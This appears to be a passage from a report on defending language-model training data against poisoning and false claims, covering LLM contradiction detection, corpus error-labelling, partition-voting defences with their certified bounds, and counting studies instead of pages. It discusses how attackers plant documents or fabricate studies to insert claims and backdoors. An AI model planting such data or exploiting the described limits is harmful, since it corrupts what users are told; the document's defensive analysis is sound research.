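Language models can look for contradictions without a ready-made graph. In *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) built a system that takes a statement from Wikipedia and searches the rest of the encyclopedia for contradictions. It flagged 44 of 700 randomly chosen statements. People confirmed 23 of the 44 flags, so nearly half were false alarms, and at least 3.3% of Wikipedia's statements conflict with another.

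On a separate test set, the system scored an inconsistent statement higher than a consistent one about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It is more useful as an assistant, since eight experienced Wikipedia editors found 64.7% more inconsistencies per hour with it than with their usual tools.

Most of the contradictions were probably honest errors. More than half involved numbers, and in 42% of those the two figures differed by only one, often in a date. Automatic deletion would therefore remove many small mistakes, but it would miss a false claim about a tea that Wikipedia never mentions, because nothing contradicts it.

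Developers have started to use similar checks on pretraining data. In *AutoData*, Meng, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3 Flash count the incorrect claims and faulty reasoning steps in part of a corpus of 553 million documents. They told it to list only errors it was confident about, so it probably skipped most claims on obscure subjects. An AI agent then used the counts to choose training text for small language models.

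The models trained on this selection predicted new text slightly better than those trained on a random one. But selecting documents by measures that are easy to compute, such as length and variety of wording, worked almost as well. The experiment was about making better models and didn't measure how many false claims the counts caught.

Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text*, changed names, dates, quantities and units in articles from Nikkei, a Japanese newspaper, and asked language models to find the wrong words without looking anything up. GPT-5.4 achieved an F1 of 52%. Newer models may do better, but a model cannot detect a false detail if it has never seen the true one and the article contains no clue.

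Checking claims is expensive but not prohibitively so. If reading a million tokens costs 10 cents, one pass over the 5.9 trillion tokens in Olmo 3's pretraining mix would cost $590,000, about a fifth of the $2.75 million it would cost to rent the cluster for the model's development. Searching for evidence on every claim would cost far more. A developer could save most of the money by checking only pages about subjects such as drug safety.

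Small models make it possible to label a whole web crawl. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) describes a model with 0.5 billion parameters that labelled 23.6 billion documents in 12 categories, including technical correctness. The developers trained it to reproduce the labels of a model with 32 billion parameters. A model that small can store relatively few facts, so its correctness labels probably depend more on how a page reads than on whether its claims are true.

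### Voting across separate models

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, proposed a defence that looks for agreement between models instead of documents:

1. Software computes a hash of each training item and uses it to assign the item to one of many slices.
2. The developer trains a separate model on each slice.
3. Every model answers each question, and the most common answer wins.

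Each planted document falls into a single slice, so it can change at most one model's vote. If that vote moves from the leading answer to the runner-up, the lead shrinks by two. When the leading answer has a votes and the runner-up has b, m planted documents can't change the result as long as

2m < a − b

For example, if 80 of 100 models describe the tea as safe and 20 describe it as dangerous, the lead is 60. An attacker who adds 29 documents can't reverse the answer, whatever those documents contain. This guarantee is mathematical and covers backdoors as well as planted claims, but it doesn't ensure that the winning answer is true.

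Levine and Feizi tested the method on image recognition. For at least half of the test images in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they could guarantee that the answer would stay the same even with more than 500 images added to the training data. On CIFAR-10, a harder collection of small photographs, the guarantee covered only nine added images.

A developer would have to split a language model's training data into hundreds or thousands of slices. To withstand 250 planted documents, the leading answer must be ahead by more than 500 votes, which requires at least 501 models even if they all agree. Withstanding 2,000 documents requires at least 4,001 models. Splitting Olmo 3's pretraining mix into 501 slices would leave just under 12 billion tokens in each. Souly and colleagues used about that much text to train models with 600 million parameters, roughly a fiftieth of Olmo 3's size.

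Total training costs might not rise, since the models would be so small. But the developer would replace one capable model with hundreds of weak ones and have to run them all for every question. The developer would also need software to identify answers that agree but are worded differently. Nobody appears to have pretrained a large language model this way.

Improved versions still have the basic drawback. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantee by using each training item in several models, which requires more training. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that partition voting is already close to the best possible defence, provided that each model learns from its slice with maximum efficiency. The argument depends on an unproved conjecture. If the conjecture holds, better protection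 requires models that need less data.

Voting also works poorly for rare knowledge. If people ask about an invented disease, the clean models may each make up a different cause, and a few poisoned models that agree could win the vote. If most of the clean models answer that they don't recognise the disease, the attack fails. But they would give the same answer about a real disease described in a single paper, because only one slice would contain that paper.

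### Counting studies instead of pages

A second team that repeats a study with its own patients adds evidence about the findings, but a hundred web pages that cite the study do not. A developer could therefore group documents by the research they rely on and count studies instead of websites. All the pages that cite one fabricated trial would then count as a single source.

The attacker would have to invent several studies by apparently unrelated teams. Five paper-mill papers would cost $15,000 at the earlier estimate of $3,000 each, compared with $75 for five domains. Preprints are free to post, so the developer would also need some evidence that each study took place.

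Raw data would help to check a claim, because investigators can search it for impossible values and duplicated patients. An attacker can fabricate raw data too, but has more chances to make a mistake in a full set of patient records than in a summary. Confirmation from the hospital that treated the patients would be stronger evidence, since the attacker doesn't control the hospital. No published pretraining pipeline appears to make any of these checks, and they would be too slow for all but a few important claims.

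Requiring replication would also remove much sound science. Many correct findings are supported by only one study, and the first warning of a rare side effect may describe just a few patients. A developer could keep such reports in the corpus but include each only once, without the repeats that high-scoring pages get, until a second team confirms the finding.
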